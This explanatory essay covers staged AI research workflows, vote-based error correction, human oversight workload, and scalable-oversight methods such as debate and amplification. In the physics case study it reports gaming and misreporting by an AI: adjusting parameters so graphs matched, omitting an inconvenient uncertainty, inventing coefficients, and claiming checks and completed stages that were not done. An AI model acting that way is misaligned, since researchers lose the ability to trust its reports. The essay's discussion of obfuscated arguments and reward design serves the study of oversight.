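| 1,000,000,000 | 8 votes |

Comparing the answers of several agents is affordable only if the subtasks are small. If each agent made 100 moves, two agents would agree only if their whole sequences matched, and one wrong move would spoil an attempt. In Meyerson and colleagues' model, the cost per move grows as 1/*p*^(*m* − 1), where *p* is the accuracy per move and *m* is the number of moves per agent. At 95% accuracy, 100-move subtasks cost about 160 times as much per move as single-move subtasks.

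The votes also have to be reasonably independent. In early tests, the model made more mistakes when its answers were very long or badly formatted, so MAKER discards such answers and asks again. This greatly reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Move 10,241 still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues printed, the model had read the list of discs on one peg from the wrong end.

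MAKER owes much of its success to the puzzle's known procedure, which every agent received in its prompt, so no agent had to plan. Each agent moved the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the last move hadn't involved that disc, and otherwise made the only legal move with another disc.

The puzzle also allows perfect handoffs. An agent needs to know only the position of the discs and the previous move, which fit on a few lines. Anchan and Sen point out that a chain of a million steps can't tolerate handoffs that fail much more than once in a million, however good the voting is. In the 20-step example, voting with a lead of three would make the steps almost perfect, but if each handoff succeeded 97% of the time, the task would still succeed only 56% of the time.

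Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, finding a way to solve a problem, from execution, carrying it out, and they say that MAKER tests execution. In a preliminary experiment, they also let agents propose ways to split up a multiplication and vote on the proposals, and the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly. But multiplication has one right answer, so votes for it are easy to count. Counting votes would be harder for a question like why a network forgets, because two good explanations could have hardly a sentence in common.

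### When every vote is wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of coloured pieces at opposite ends of a row must swap places by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces on each side, this takes 195 moves. The agents again received a correct strategy and made one move each, chosen by a lead of three votes.

OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12, and never with 13. The method failed on a task thousands of times shorter than MAKER's because the model was wrong more than half the time on a few moves, though it was nearly perfect on most.

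Voting makes errors more likely on a move where the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time, it wins about 23% of the time when the system requires a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it requires a lead of ten. Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model has this problem. A model that is right 99% of the time on every move has the same average as one that is always right on 99% of moves and always wrong on the rest, but only the first can benefit from voting.

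Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by splitting the task less. When the votes on a move disagreed, their system prompted the model to work out the next eight moves together, starting from the current position or the one before, and took its votes from those longer answers. This raised o4-mini's success with 13 pieces from zero to 76%. A wrong move often leads to trouble a few moves later, which a model can detect and correct if it looks ahead, but not if it works out only one move.

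Different models also had trouble with different moves, which suggests using one model to check another. This helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences related to each other. The usual formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of *n* judges is

*n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)*

where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the main test it was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, when independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one question in eleven.

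Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and deliberately included questions on which those people disagreed. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible answers, and checks on calculations or code might be more independent. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes on other questions too, especially if they come from the same developer or share a base design. The more accurate models had more errors in common, so the best available checker may also be the most likely to miss the best available worker's mistakes.

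### A physics calculation in 102 tasks

In December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz set out to have Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a real research project. The goal was to correct a prediction about the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. At one point in the distribution of this number, the usual approximations break down and predict a spike that isn't there. Schwartz chose the project because it was technical but well defined, suitable for a second-year graduate student, and because he was confident he could do it himself. He limited himself to giving instructions in words and never edited a file.

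He first asked for the whole paper in a single prompt, and every leading model failed. He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each write a plan, merged the plans with their help, and had Claude break the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. The stages ran from the geometry of the collisions through the central formula to the final documentation. Claude saved each task's result in a separate file, summarized each stage, and read its earlier summaries before starting something new. It also revised the plan as it learned more, so the stages weren't strictly fixed.

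The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours. After three days, Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft that looked professional, with graphs that matched expectations.

Schwartz calls the organisation "enormously helpful", and his account suggests three reasons:

- Claude could look up earlier results without having to keep them all in its context. When it crashed in the second stage and lost its context, the files were still there.
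- Comparing the draft with the task files, one at a time, often turned up formulas in the paper that didn't match Claude's own notes.
- Numbered tasks made omissions easy to see. Claude announced that it was ready for the second stage after finishing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. Schwartz noticed because the plan listed 14.

The list didn't stop Claude from skipping the tasks, though. A person had to count them, but a scaffold with a gate that checked for 14 files would have caught this error with very little extra work.

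No such gate would have caught the other errors. Claude had been adjusting parameters to make its graphs agree with the simulations. When Schwartz asked for an uncertainty band around the prediction, Claude left out one source because its effect looked too large, then smoothed the curve. When he asked it to verify its formulas, it produced documents with invented coefficients, and it often reported that it had checked something when it hadn't.

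The most serious error was in the central formula, which divides the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Claude had taken the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. All later tasks depended on it, so they could follow correctly from their inputs and still produce wrong results. Schwartz also missed the error at first, because the formula looked natural, and it took him hours to establish that it was the problem. He then told Claude which part was wrong and told it to derive a new one from first principles. Claude did, and then corrected the calculations that followed.

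A chain of stages can hide an error in this way. Each task file was consistent with the one before, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. A mismatch between the final prediction and the simulation might have helped trace the error to the formula, but Claude had removed mismatches by adjusting the parameters.

Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations. This worked fairly well. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. But in a few places all three left out the same kind of term, and only Schwartz noticed.

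The most useful checks were ones physicists have long used on this kind of work. For example, the final prediction must not depend on the arbitrary energy scale that the method introduces, and the new formula must reproduce simpler results physicists already trust. Both of these checks exposed mistakes. Claude could carry out a check in about five minutes once Schwartz had named it, but it didn't know which ones to use.

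The finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), presents a new formula that removes the false spike. The project took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that it would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a student.

This evidence comes from one project with one expert, described in an article on the website of Claude's developer. There was no comparison with an unstaged version under the same supervision, since the failed single prompt lacked both the stages and Schwartz's corrections. Opus 4.5 is also a year old, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But long projects require high accuracy on each task. If each of 102 tasks has a 99% chance of being right and nobody checks them, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%, the same as for 20 tasks at 95%.

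### Where to put the boundaries

Splitting a task prevents errors when someone can check a stage's result without redoing the stage and the check is unlikely to repeat the work's mistakes. Schwartz's standard tests meet both conditions, while asking Claude whether it had verified its work met neither. The tests take minutes where the calculation took hours, and they can expose a wrong formula even if nobody knows how it went wrong.

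MAKER is a partial exception, since it checks each move by repeating it at least three times. This is practical because each move takes only a few hundred words of work and has a one-line answer. Repeating a literature review three times would be expensive, and the three versions wouldn't match even if all of them were good.

The five-stage assistant investigating the forgetful network could have a good gate after its experiment. Before using its measurement on the real network, the assistant could try it on a network that had never seen the first task and on another that had just learned it. If the measurement gives the same result for both, it can't show whether the knowledge is still there. This test takes little work and doesn't depend on the assistant's opinion of its own code.

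Separating reading from forming a hypothesis is harder to justify. A program can confirm that the cited papers exist, but checking whether the assistant missed an important one requires another search, and a hypothesis can be falsifiable and still be poor. A check between these stages would catch few of the errors that matter, and the second stage would still lose whatever the notes leave out. The developer would do better to keep the two stages together unless the reading has filled so much of the context that the model's work is getting worse.

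## How does staging change the work left to the person?

A person often has to do the checks between stages. In Schwartz's physics project, Claude did the calculations and the writing, while Schwartz counted the tasks, chose the tests and spent hours tracing an incorrect formula. He saved months overall, but the work left to him was some of the hardest in the project.

### Stating, following, checking and repairing

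Suppose a researcher asks the five-stage assistant why her network forgets. She has to state the task, including which network she means and what would count as an answer. While the assistant works, she has to keep track of what it has done and what comes next. She has to check its results, for instance by asking whether accuracy on the first task is a sensible measure. If it isn't, she has to repair the work by saying what should change and making sure the later stages change with it.

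Staging can make one part of the person's work easier and another harder. Five milestones are easier to follow than a log of everything the agent did, but a gate at each one means more checking. A mistake is easy to repair if the person catches it before other work depends on it, but if they miss it, they may have five documents to correct.

### What NASA-TLX measures

Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) questionnaire at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, ratings run from 0 to 100, and a high performance rating means failure, so a higher number always means more load.

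Many studies simply average the six ratings. In the full procedure, people also compare the scales two at a time, which makes 15 pairs, and say which of each pair added more to their workload. A scale's weight *w* is the number of times they chose it, and the total is

*W = Σ wᵢrᵢ / 15*

where *r* is the rating. Someone who has just reviewed five stages might answer like this:

| | Mental | Physical | Time | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
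|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 70 | 5 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 55 |
| Weight | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The simple average is 43 and the weighted score is 58, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same version.

The questionnaire's total score doesn't separate the effort of stating, following, checking and repairing. If staging halved the effort of following the work and doubled the effort of checking it, the total might not change. Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Proactivity*, add that the questionnaire can't track load from moment to moment or distinguish the load caused by the assistant's replies from the load caused by the person's own prompts. Asking people to fill it in every few minutes would disrupt the work being studied.

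It also measures how hard the work felt, which is a poor indicator of how well someone did it. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it will report a very low workload. A study of staging therefore needs to count errors as well.

Moving a person's effort to the start of a task can reduce the total, as a small pilot study illustrates. In *Asking Questions the Right Way*, Sankar, Yadav and colleagues (2026) built a system that interviews the user before any work starts and writes the prompt from the answers. When four people tried it, their prompts contained 91% of the elements the researchers were looking for, compared with 42% unaided. Each person got a satisfactory answer in one turn, compared with one to twelve turns on their own, and the average NASA-TLX score, which measures perceived workload, fell from 39.6 to 21.7. The likely reason is that users spent more effort stating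 what they wanted and less correcting the results. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that four people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

### Do smaller pieces help people catch errors?

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2024) compared ordinary chat with two ways of dividing up a data analysis. All three systems used GPT-4 Turbo, which is long out of date.

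The Phasewise system used fixed staging. It took every task through the same three phases: assumptions about the data, a plan, and the code. Users could edit the output of each phase before moving on. The Stepwise system proposed one small subgoal at a time and ran the code for it before proposing the next, which is closer to adaptive decomposition. The chat system listed its assumptions and immediately ran code for the whole task, so users had to send another message to change anything.

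Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python did two tasks with each system. The researchers had chosen and altered the data so that the AI always failed without help. One task was to find the five best-rated Nivea products, and the AI overlooked the brand's sub-brands and failed to clean the ratings column. Participants knew their job was to find such mistakes.

Participants felt more in control with both staged systems than with chat and thought mistakes were easier to find and fix, but their results were much the same. They solved 101 of the 108 tasks within 15 minutes, failing once with chat, twice with Phasewise and four times with Stepwise. In 31 cases they said they had finished while an error remained. The experimenter gave 13 hints with chat, ten with Phasewise and eight with Stepwise, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.606). Tasks took about nine minutes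 with chat, ten with Stepwise and eleven with Phasewise, also not a significant difference.

With only 18 people, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and a drop from 13 hints to eight would be useful if real. The participants' comments are more informative about what took effort. Phasewise showed so much at once that people felt significantly more overwhelmed than with chat. Stepwise was easier to take in, but several people disliked not knowing what it would do next. Correcting mistakes was awkward in both, because changing an early step made the system regenerate all the later ones and discard the user's edits to them, so some people avoided correcting early steps. Another participant "felt less need for validation" after inspecting each step, which is risky when an error shows up only in the combined result.

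*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with 233 people recruited online. Each person used extracts from Wikipedia to judge whether ten claims were true, then saw an AI system's verdict and could change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the ten. Each claim could be divided into three smaller facts. For a claim about a trade agreement, these were whether it was a treaty, whether it extended the trading system to services, and whether all members of the World Trade Organization had joined it.

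The participants worked in one of four ways. The last two columns of this table average He and colleagues' results for the individual claims.

| What participants did | All ten claims right | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's verdict | 71% | 86% | 34% |
| Did the same, but also saw the AI's answer on each fact | 67% | 86% | 24% |
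| Judged each fact themselves before seeing the AI's answers | 66% | 80% | 34% |
| Did that, and also rated how useful each document was | 62% | 74% | 32% |

Across all four groups, people were right 66% of the time, compared with 70% for the AI alone. Only the group that saw no steps did as well as the AI.

He and colleagues conclude that working through the steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading. On the three claims with misleading advice, people who worked through the steps did better than those who only saw them, but no better than those who saw no steps. The results varied a lot from claim to claim. On one, 26% of the people who worked through the steps were right, against 9% of those who saw no steps. On another, the figures were 15% and 33%. People who worked through the steps also rejected the AI's advice more often when it was right.

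In the study in the table's second row, He et al. scored how well people stuck to a correct first answer when the AI then gave a wrong one. The average was 0.73 for people who saw no steps, 0.65 for those who had judged the facts themselves, and 0.47 for those who only saw the AI's steps. The list of intermediate results apparently made a wrong conclusion more convincing. This is a warning for designers of research assistants, because a researcher who skims five finished milestones is in much the same position as the people who only saw the AI's steps.

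People using the most detailed workflow, which required them to rate the documents, reported significantly more mental demand on NASA-TLX than every other group, and more frustration than the group without steps. The groups did not differ significantly on the other four scales. Steps may still help some people. Among those who judged the separate facts, the half who did so more accurately got 70% of the whole claims right, compared with 58% for the other half, though careful readers would probably do better at both tasks with or without the workflow.

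### Load that comes from the assistant

Stages could also reduce workload by keeping an assistant's replies to the point. Lepine and colleagues studied 34 finance professionals who had up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre company using GPT-4o. Their prompts averaged 34 words, and the replies averaged 404. Experts then graded 101 parts of each report.

The researchers estimated two kinds of load from the transcripts. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the task. Extraneous load is the avoidable effort of dealing with information that is badly organised, badly timed or irrelevant. They measured extraneous load by how far the replies strayed from what the person was working on. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, an increase of one standard deviation in extraneous load was associated with a drop of about 0.47 points, compared with 0.15 for intrinsic load. Using more of the AI's material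 was associated with a rise of about 0.35.

Switching to a different subtask without being asked was the model behaviour that best predicted poor work. Less experienced people seemed to suffer most. Extraneous load was associated with a drop of 0.61 points for them and 0.22 points for more experienced people, though the smaller drop could be due to chance.

An assistant in its data-collection stage has less opportunity to volunteer a final valuation, so staging might prevent some of this. Milestones are also good times to interrupt. Lepine and colleagues review earlier research in which people found help less disruptive at the end of a subtask than in the middle.

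However, the study was observational and didn't test a staged assistant. Someone who is struggling may write muddled prompts, get muddled replies and produce a poor report, in which case the load would be a symptom of the trouble. Muddled prompts did tend to get muddled replies. The estimates also describe the text of the conversations and may not match how the participants felt.

### How often should a person step in?

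*AutoResearchClaw* reports a test of seven levels of intervention in its 23-stage pipeline. At each level, the system ran once on each of ten topics, from an idea to a finished paper. The published acceptance rates exclude runs that produced no valid paper, so the last column here counts accepted papers out of all ten topics.

| Level | Where advice came in | Valid papers | Mean quality (1–10) | Papers scoring 5 or more |
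|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature shortlist, experiment design, final quality check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | Those three, plus hypotheses, analysis and draft | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight phase boundaries | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature shortlist, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
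| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final quality check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

Involving a person at six chosen points (CoPilot) scored much higher than requiring approval at every stage (Step-by-Step). CoPilot's average leaves out two topics where it produced nothing valid, but this doesn't explain its lead. In comparisons limited to topics that both levels completed, it beat Step-by-Step by 2.16 points and Full-Auto by 3.21. If failed topics count as zero, however, CoPilot's average drops to 5.8 while Step-by-Step's stays at 5.19, so someone who needs a paper on a particular topic has less reason to prefer CoPilot.

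According to the appendix, scripts rather than people supplied all the interventions, so this result isn't evidence that people get tired of approving things. Most of the interventions in Step-by-Step were plain approvals. Each level received the same advice at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have had all the advice that CoPilot had at the six chosen points. *AutoResearchClaw* suggests that the approvals at other stages added "noise without information", which is possible because text in the context can distract a model. CoPilot also allowed extra pauses, which may have brought in more advice, and with one run per topic, some of the gap could be luck.

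The number of interventions is uncertain too. The table in *AutoResearchClaw* gives six for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. The larger figures might include extra pauses and repeat visits to stages after a loop. Neither set of counts measures workload, because reviewing an experiment design takes far longer than approving a time estimate. It is also unclear how independent the quality scores were. In the one case *AutoResearchClaw* describes in detail, the score came from the system's own final quality check, which is also one of the points where CoPilot received advice.

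Early and late advice together raised average quality by 3.24 points over no advice, much more than early advice alone (0.25) or late advice alone (1.05). *AutoResearchClaw* offers a plausible explanation. Early advice makes the experiment feasible. On one topic, it cut a design from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified the statistical tests. Without late advice, the paper can still claim more than the experiment found. Late advice corrects the claims but can't supply missing evidence. Of the 13 runs across all levels that failed to produce a valid paper, 11 stopped at the drafting stage, which can't start without usable measurements.

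The late-only runs also show roughly how noisy these results are. They had no more help than Full-Auto until the analysis stage, so their experiments should have worked about as often. Yet only six of the runs produced a valid paper, compared with eight for Full-Auto. A difference of two topics in this table therefore means little.

### When a gate saves work and when it only moves it

An assistant's ability may vary a great deal between stages, so a person could put her few interventions where it is weakest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimates for October were 79% for monitoring training runs (watching whether a model is learning as it should) and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates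 Vary by Task* (2026).

A rough calculation shows why the difference matters. Let *q* be the chance that a stage's result is wrong, *d* the share of errors that the person catches, *L* the extra time an error would cost her if she found it later, and *c* the time she spends checking. On average, the gate saves her work if

*q · d · L > c*

Suppose that a check takes ten minutes and catches half of all errors, and that an error found later adds two hours of work. If the work is wrong 75% of the time, as with the serving code, each check saves an average of 0.75 × 0.5 × 120 = 45 minutes. At the 21% failure rate for monitoring, it saves 12.6 minutes, slightly more than the ten she spends checking. If the stage failed only 5% of the time, the ten-minute check would save just three minutes.

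The stage that fails most often isn't always the best place for a gate, because *L* and *c* also vary between stages. A program can easily detect serving code that crashes, while a missed warning in a training run can ruin everything built on the resulting model. If a missed warning wasted ten hours instead of two, checking the monitoring would save about an hour each time. If an agent fails three times out of four, the person may do better to write the code herself, or to agree on a design with the agent first, than to keep rejecting its attempts.

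The best places for gates also change quickly. Between March and October, OpenAI's estimate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A developer who fixed the gates in spring would probably have had some in the wrong places by autumn.

Staging lowers a person's workload when she can judge a result quickly and an error would be hard to fix later. It only moves the work if she has to reconstruct the whole project to judge one part, or if a correction at one gate means rereading everything after it. The users who avoided editing early steps in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study had run into this rereading problem. Some of them suggested that the scaffold mark the steps affected by an edit and keep the user's changes, which would have made those gates more useful.

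### When approval becomes routine

If a person approves nearly everything at a gate, she may stop reading closely. *AutoResearchClaw* describes a feature called SmartPause that is meant to reduce such approvals. It pauses the run when the system's estimated uncertainty at a stage is high. It also adjusts to her past decisions, pausing more often at stages where she tends to overrule the system and no longer pausing at stages where she almost always agrees.

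This works if she approves results because they are good. But suppose 20% of the results at a stage are wrong and she spots every error in what she reads. If she reads everything, she approves 80%. If she is busy, reads one result in four and approves the rest unread, she approves 95%. The higher approval rate would lead the system to ask her less often, even though the stage is no better and she now misses most of the errors. To tell the two situations apart, a developer could occasionally insert a result with a known error and record whether she finds it, or have a colleague check a random sample of what she approved.

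It would also help to ask the person a more specific question than whether she approves. In the run whose meaningless zeros got past *AutoResearchClaw*'s number check, the unaided system compared eight ways of testing a model on small samples, and all eight gave the same result. Another automatic check flagged this, but the run continued and the paper scored 4.0. In the CoPilot run, the system received scripted advice to make sure the methods gave different results, and the paper scored 8.0. A person shown the warning about identical results would have needed only a few seconds to see that the experiment had failed.

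## Does dividing the work make AI easier to check and to train?

Someone can notice eight identical results in seconds, although judging the whole paper might take her a day. AI safety researchers hope to use this difference to supervise AI systems on work too long or too difficult for anyone to judge directly, a problem they call scalable oversight. They assume that a person who can't judge a whole result may still be able to judge its parts, and that if all the parts are sound, the whole is sound. If both assumptions are true, people could supervise such work by checking its parts, and could train the systems by rewarding good parts.

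### Training on answers to smaller questions

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method based on this argument, called iterated amplification. One of their examples is a comparison of two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can tell at a glance which is better, and it would take ten years to see how a design turned out. The method works like this:

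1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and whom it would serve badly.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains the model to give that combined answer directly.
5. The cycle starts again with the improved model, which can now help with harder questions.

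At first the model's answers are random, so it learns only what the person could have answered alone. After that, the person working with several copies of the model should always do a little better than one copy, which gives the model something to learn from. A small improvement is enough, such as ten copies together doing 10% better than one, even if they take much longer.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where a given item would be after up to 63 shuffles. To find its place after 40 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 20, and then where an item starting there would be after 20 more. The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that split up the questions, while ordinary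 training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

However, that procedure was a program written for each puzzle, so no person had to split anything. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments don't show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks. The puzzles also divide perfectly, since two right answers about 20 shuffles always give the right answer about 40.

The finished model answers the whole question at once instead of dividing it, possibly using a quite different method. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. So even if dividing tasks is the best way to train a research assistant, the assistant might do better research without stages.

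### People who see only one step

Ought (2020), a research non-profit, tested whether people could evaluate an argument by judging its steps separately. The experiment was part of its work on "factored cognition", the idea that a group can do complicated thinking even if each member sees only a small piece of it. Participants judged arguments for claims about film reviews, but each person saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument.

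When participants saw only the overall claim, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. They did better when the argument was split into one or two levels of steps. Ought concluded that this kind of checking can distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but described the analysis as exploratory. A film review is short enough for one person to read, so the researchers could know the right answers, but the task was much easier than judging a research project.

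In 2022, Ought's founders argued more generally that developers should supervise how an AI system reaches its answers. The results of a research plan may not be known for years, and a system trained only on results may learn to produce whatever scores well. The argument is attractive for open-ended research, which has no agreed score to train on, but this kind of supervision requires steps that people can judge.

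Wu, Ouyang and colleagues tried the approach on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). A fixed program cut each book into passages short enough for GPT-3's 2,048-token context window. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People trained the model by comparing two summaries of the same text and choosing the better one. They had to read only a passage or a few short summaries, so each comparison cost less than a fiftieth of the cost of having someone read the book.

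The summaries were sensible, but only about 5% of the books got one as good as a person would write. Many left out important details or missed the wider context. GPT-3 was weak by today's standards, but dividing the book probably caused some of these problems too. Suppose a detective novel mentions the gardener's muddy boots in chapter two, and in chapter thirty they prove his guilt. Someone comparing two summaries of chapter two has no reason to prefer the one that mentions the boots. If the boots are left out, no later summary can restore them, and the book's summary can't explain how the detective solved the case.

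Both summaries of chapter two would be accurate, so each part could pass inspection even if the whole were poor. Notes from a research assistant's reading stage can fail in the same way. So the second premise is true only if "sound" includes keeping everything that later parts turn out to depend on.

The division made some errors easier to trace. If the final summary contained a surprising fact, a person could follow it through the lower summaries to the passage it came from. This works for material that was wrongly included, but not for omissions.

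### When nobody can find the wrong step

Debate is another proposed method of oversight, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each round focuses on one disputed part of the argument, until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. The judge doesn't have to examine the whole argument, because each system has an incentive to point out the weakest part of the other's argument.

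Barnes and Christiano tested this in 2020 with human debaters. They reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, which they call an obfuscated argument.

Suppose, for example, that the dishonest debater claims 8,633 is prime. If it weren't, it would be divisible by some number from 2 to 92, so she makes 91 statements, each saying that one of these numbers doesn't divide it. All are true except the one about 89, since 8,633 = 89 × 97. A judge who checks ten of the statements at random has only an 11% chance of finding the false one.

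With a number this small, the judge could check all 91. But a number with hundreds of digits has far too many candidates to try. A quick calculation called a primality test can still show that the number has factors, without showing what they are. Both debaters then know that one of the statements is false, but not which one.

The judge can't reject an argument just because the opponent says "there's a mistake in there somewhere", since a dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct argument. Honest arguments can be very long too. Barnes and Christiano began to write out two on physics questions, and each had around 30 steps before it was half finished. If such an argument had 60 steps and the judge was 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them were right would be only 55%, assuming independent errors.

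Barnes and Christiano didn't think the example about factors would fool a judge in practice, because a proof that the primality test works is clearly easier to check than a claim to have ruled out every factor. They were more worried by their physics debates, in which the dishonest arguments looked much like the honest ones. As far as they could tell, they could build a dishonest argument like this for every physics question they had studied.

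This refutes the version of the second premise that people would have to use, namely that the whole is sound if nobody has found a fault in any part, but not the premise as stated, because an obfuscated argument does contain an unsound part.

This matters even when a research assistant is honest, as the wrong formula in Schwartz's physics project showed. Training could make such errors more common. If a developer rewards a model whenever a reviewer finds nothing wrong, work with an undetected mistake gets the same reward as correct work and may be easier to produce.

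### Doubting the parts without finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One AI system, the prover, splits its argument into parts. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with the chosen part until it is small enough for a human judge. In each round the prover earns

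*w · a · (v − p)*

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here *p* is the estimated probability, and *a* is 1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, *v* is the judge's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, it comes from the estimator's own answers about the next set of parts. The weight *w* grows from round to round, so the judge's verdict counts most.

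Now suppose the prover claims that 8,633 is prime, and pretend that neither side can find the factor. The estimator knows that exactly one of the 91 statements is false, so it gives each a probability of 90/91 and the overall claim a probability of zero. The prover picks a statement at random and calls the estimate too low. If the statement is true, which happens 90 times in 91, she gains 1/91. If it is false, she loses 90/91. On average she gains nothing, and calling the estimates too high doesn't help either. The estimator has rejected the argument without knowing where it goes wrong. (A real debate would use a few ranges of numbers at a time, because the estimator's computing costs grow exponentially with the number of parts.)

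The difficulty is that an estimator could treat a correct argument in the same way, giving every part a small chance of being false and the conclusion a large one. To let an honest prover win, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that her argument is stable. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be no more than

*ρ · ε*

where *ρ* is a fairly small number. They give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug support it, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, which gives a *ρ* of 4. In a chain of 20 steps that all have to be right, a 1% chance of error in each step can mean a 20% chance that the conclusion is wrong, so *ρ* is 20.

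The honest prover is guaranteed a reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of times the argument divides into smaller parts. When *d* is 3, that is 1/256 for a *ρ* of 4 and 1/160,000 for a *ρ* of 20. The smaller of these rewards would be very hard to train on. When no stable argument exists, the method rejects the claim, even if it is true. This is safe but makes the method less useful for the long chains of reasoning common in research.

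The method also assumes that the honest prover can answer every question that comes up, and that the two systems have similar abilities. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in a July 2026 revision. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) gave a plainer account of the method in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a comment on that account, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that she didn't think it solved the examples she had started from. She said her problem had always been how to accept long honest arguments, and that it was already possible to reject anything that might be obfuscated.

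The theory suggests a way to make a research assistant's conclusions easier to check. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that an argument can be made stable if enough independent evidence supports it. For example, if an assistant bases its conclusion that a network's knowledge is hidden on a single five-stage experiment, every stage has to be right. Running several different experiments would let the conclusion survive a fault in one of them. But the experiments would have to be independent, and three that measured accuracy with the same faulty code would count as one. It is an open question whether human judges can reliably recognise such dependence.

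### How a milestone becomes a reward

Checks can also serve as training signals. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. With outcome supervision, the reward depends only on the finished work *y*:

*R = g(y)*

With process supervision, it is the sum of the scores *s* for each of the *T* steps:

*R = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T*

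A milestone reward lies in between. It adds a bonus *w* for each of the *n* milestones the work passes, with *m* equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

*R = g(y) + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ*

Milestone rewards are attractive for long tasks because models rarely complete the whole task early in training. If a model gets through each of five stages 30% of the time, it completes all five about once in 412 attempts. With a reward only for the final outcome, it learns almost nothing from the other 411, whereas with a bonus for the first milestone, it earns some reward in 30% of attempts.

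The bonuses can also reinforce the wrong behavior. Suppose a research assistant can use a familiar method that nearly always passes the gates but rarely explains anything, or an unfamiliar one that often fails them but is more likely to find the right explanation. The assistant earns a reward of 1 for a right explanation. If it fails a gate, it loses the bonus but can continue the run.

| | Familiar method | Unfamiliar method |
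|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing each of five gates | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of a right explanation | 10% | 30% |
| Average reward, outcome only | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average reward with 0.1 per milestone | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Average reward with 0.2 per milestone | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With the larger bonus, training would favour the method that is right a third as often.

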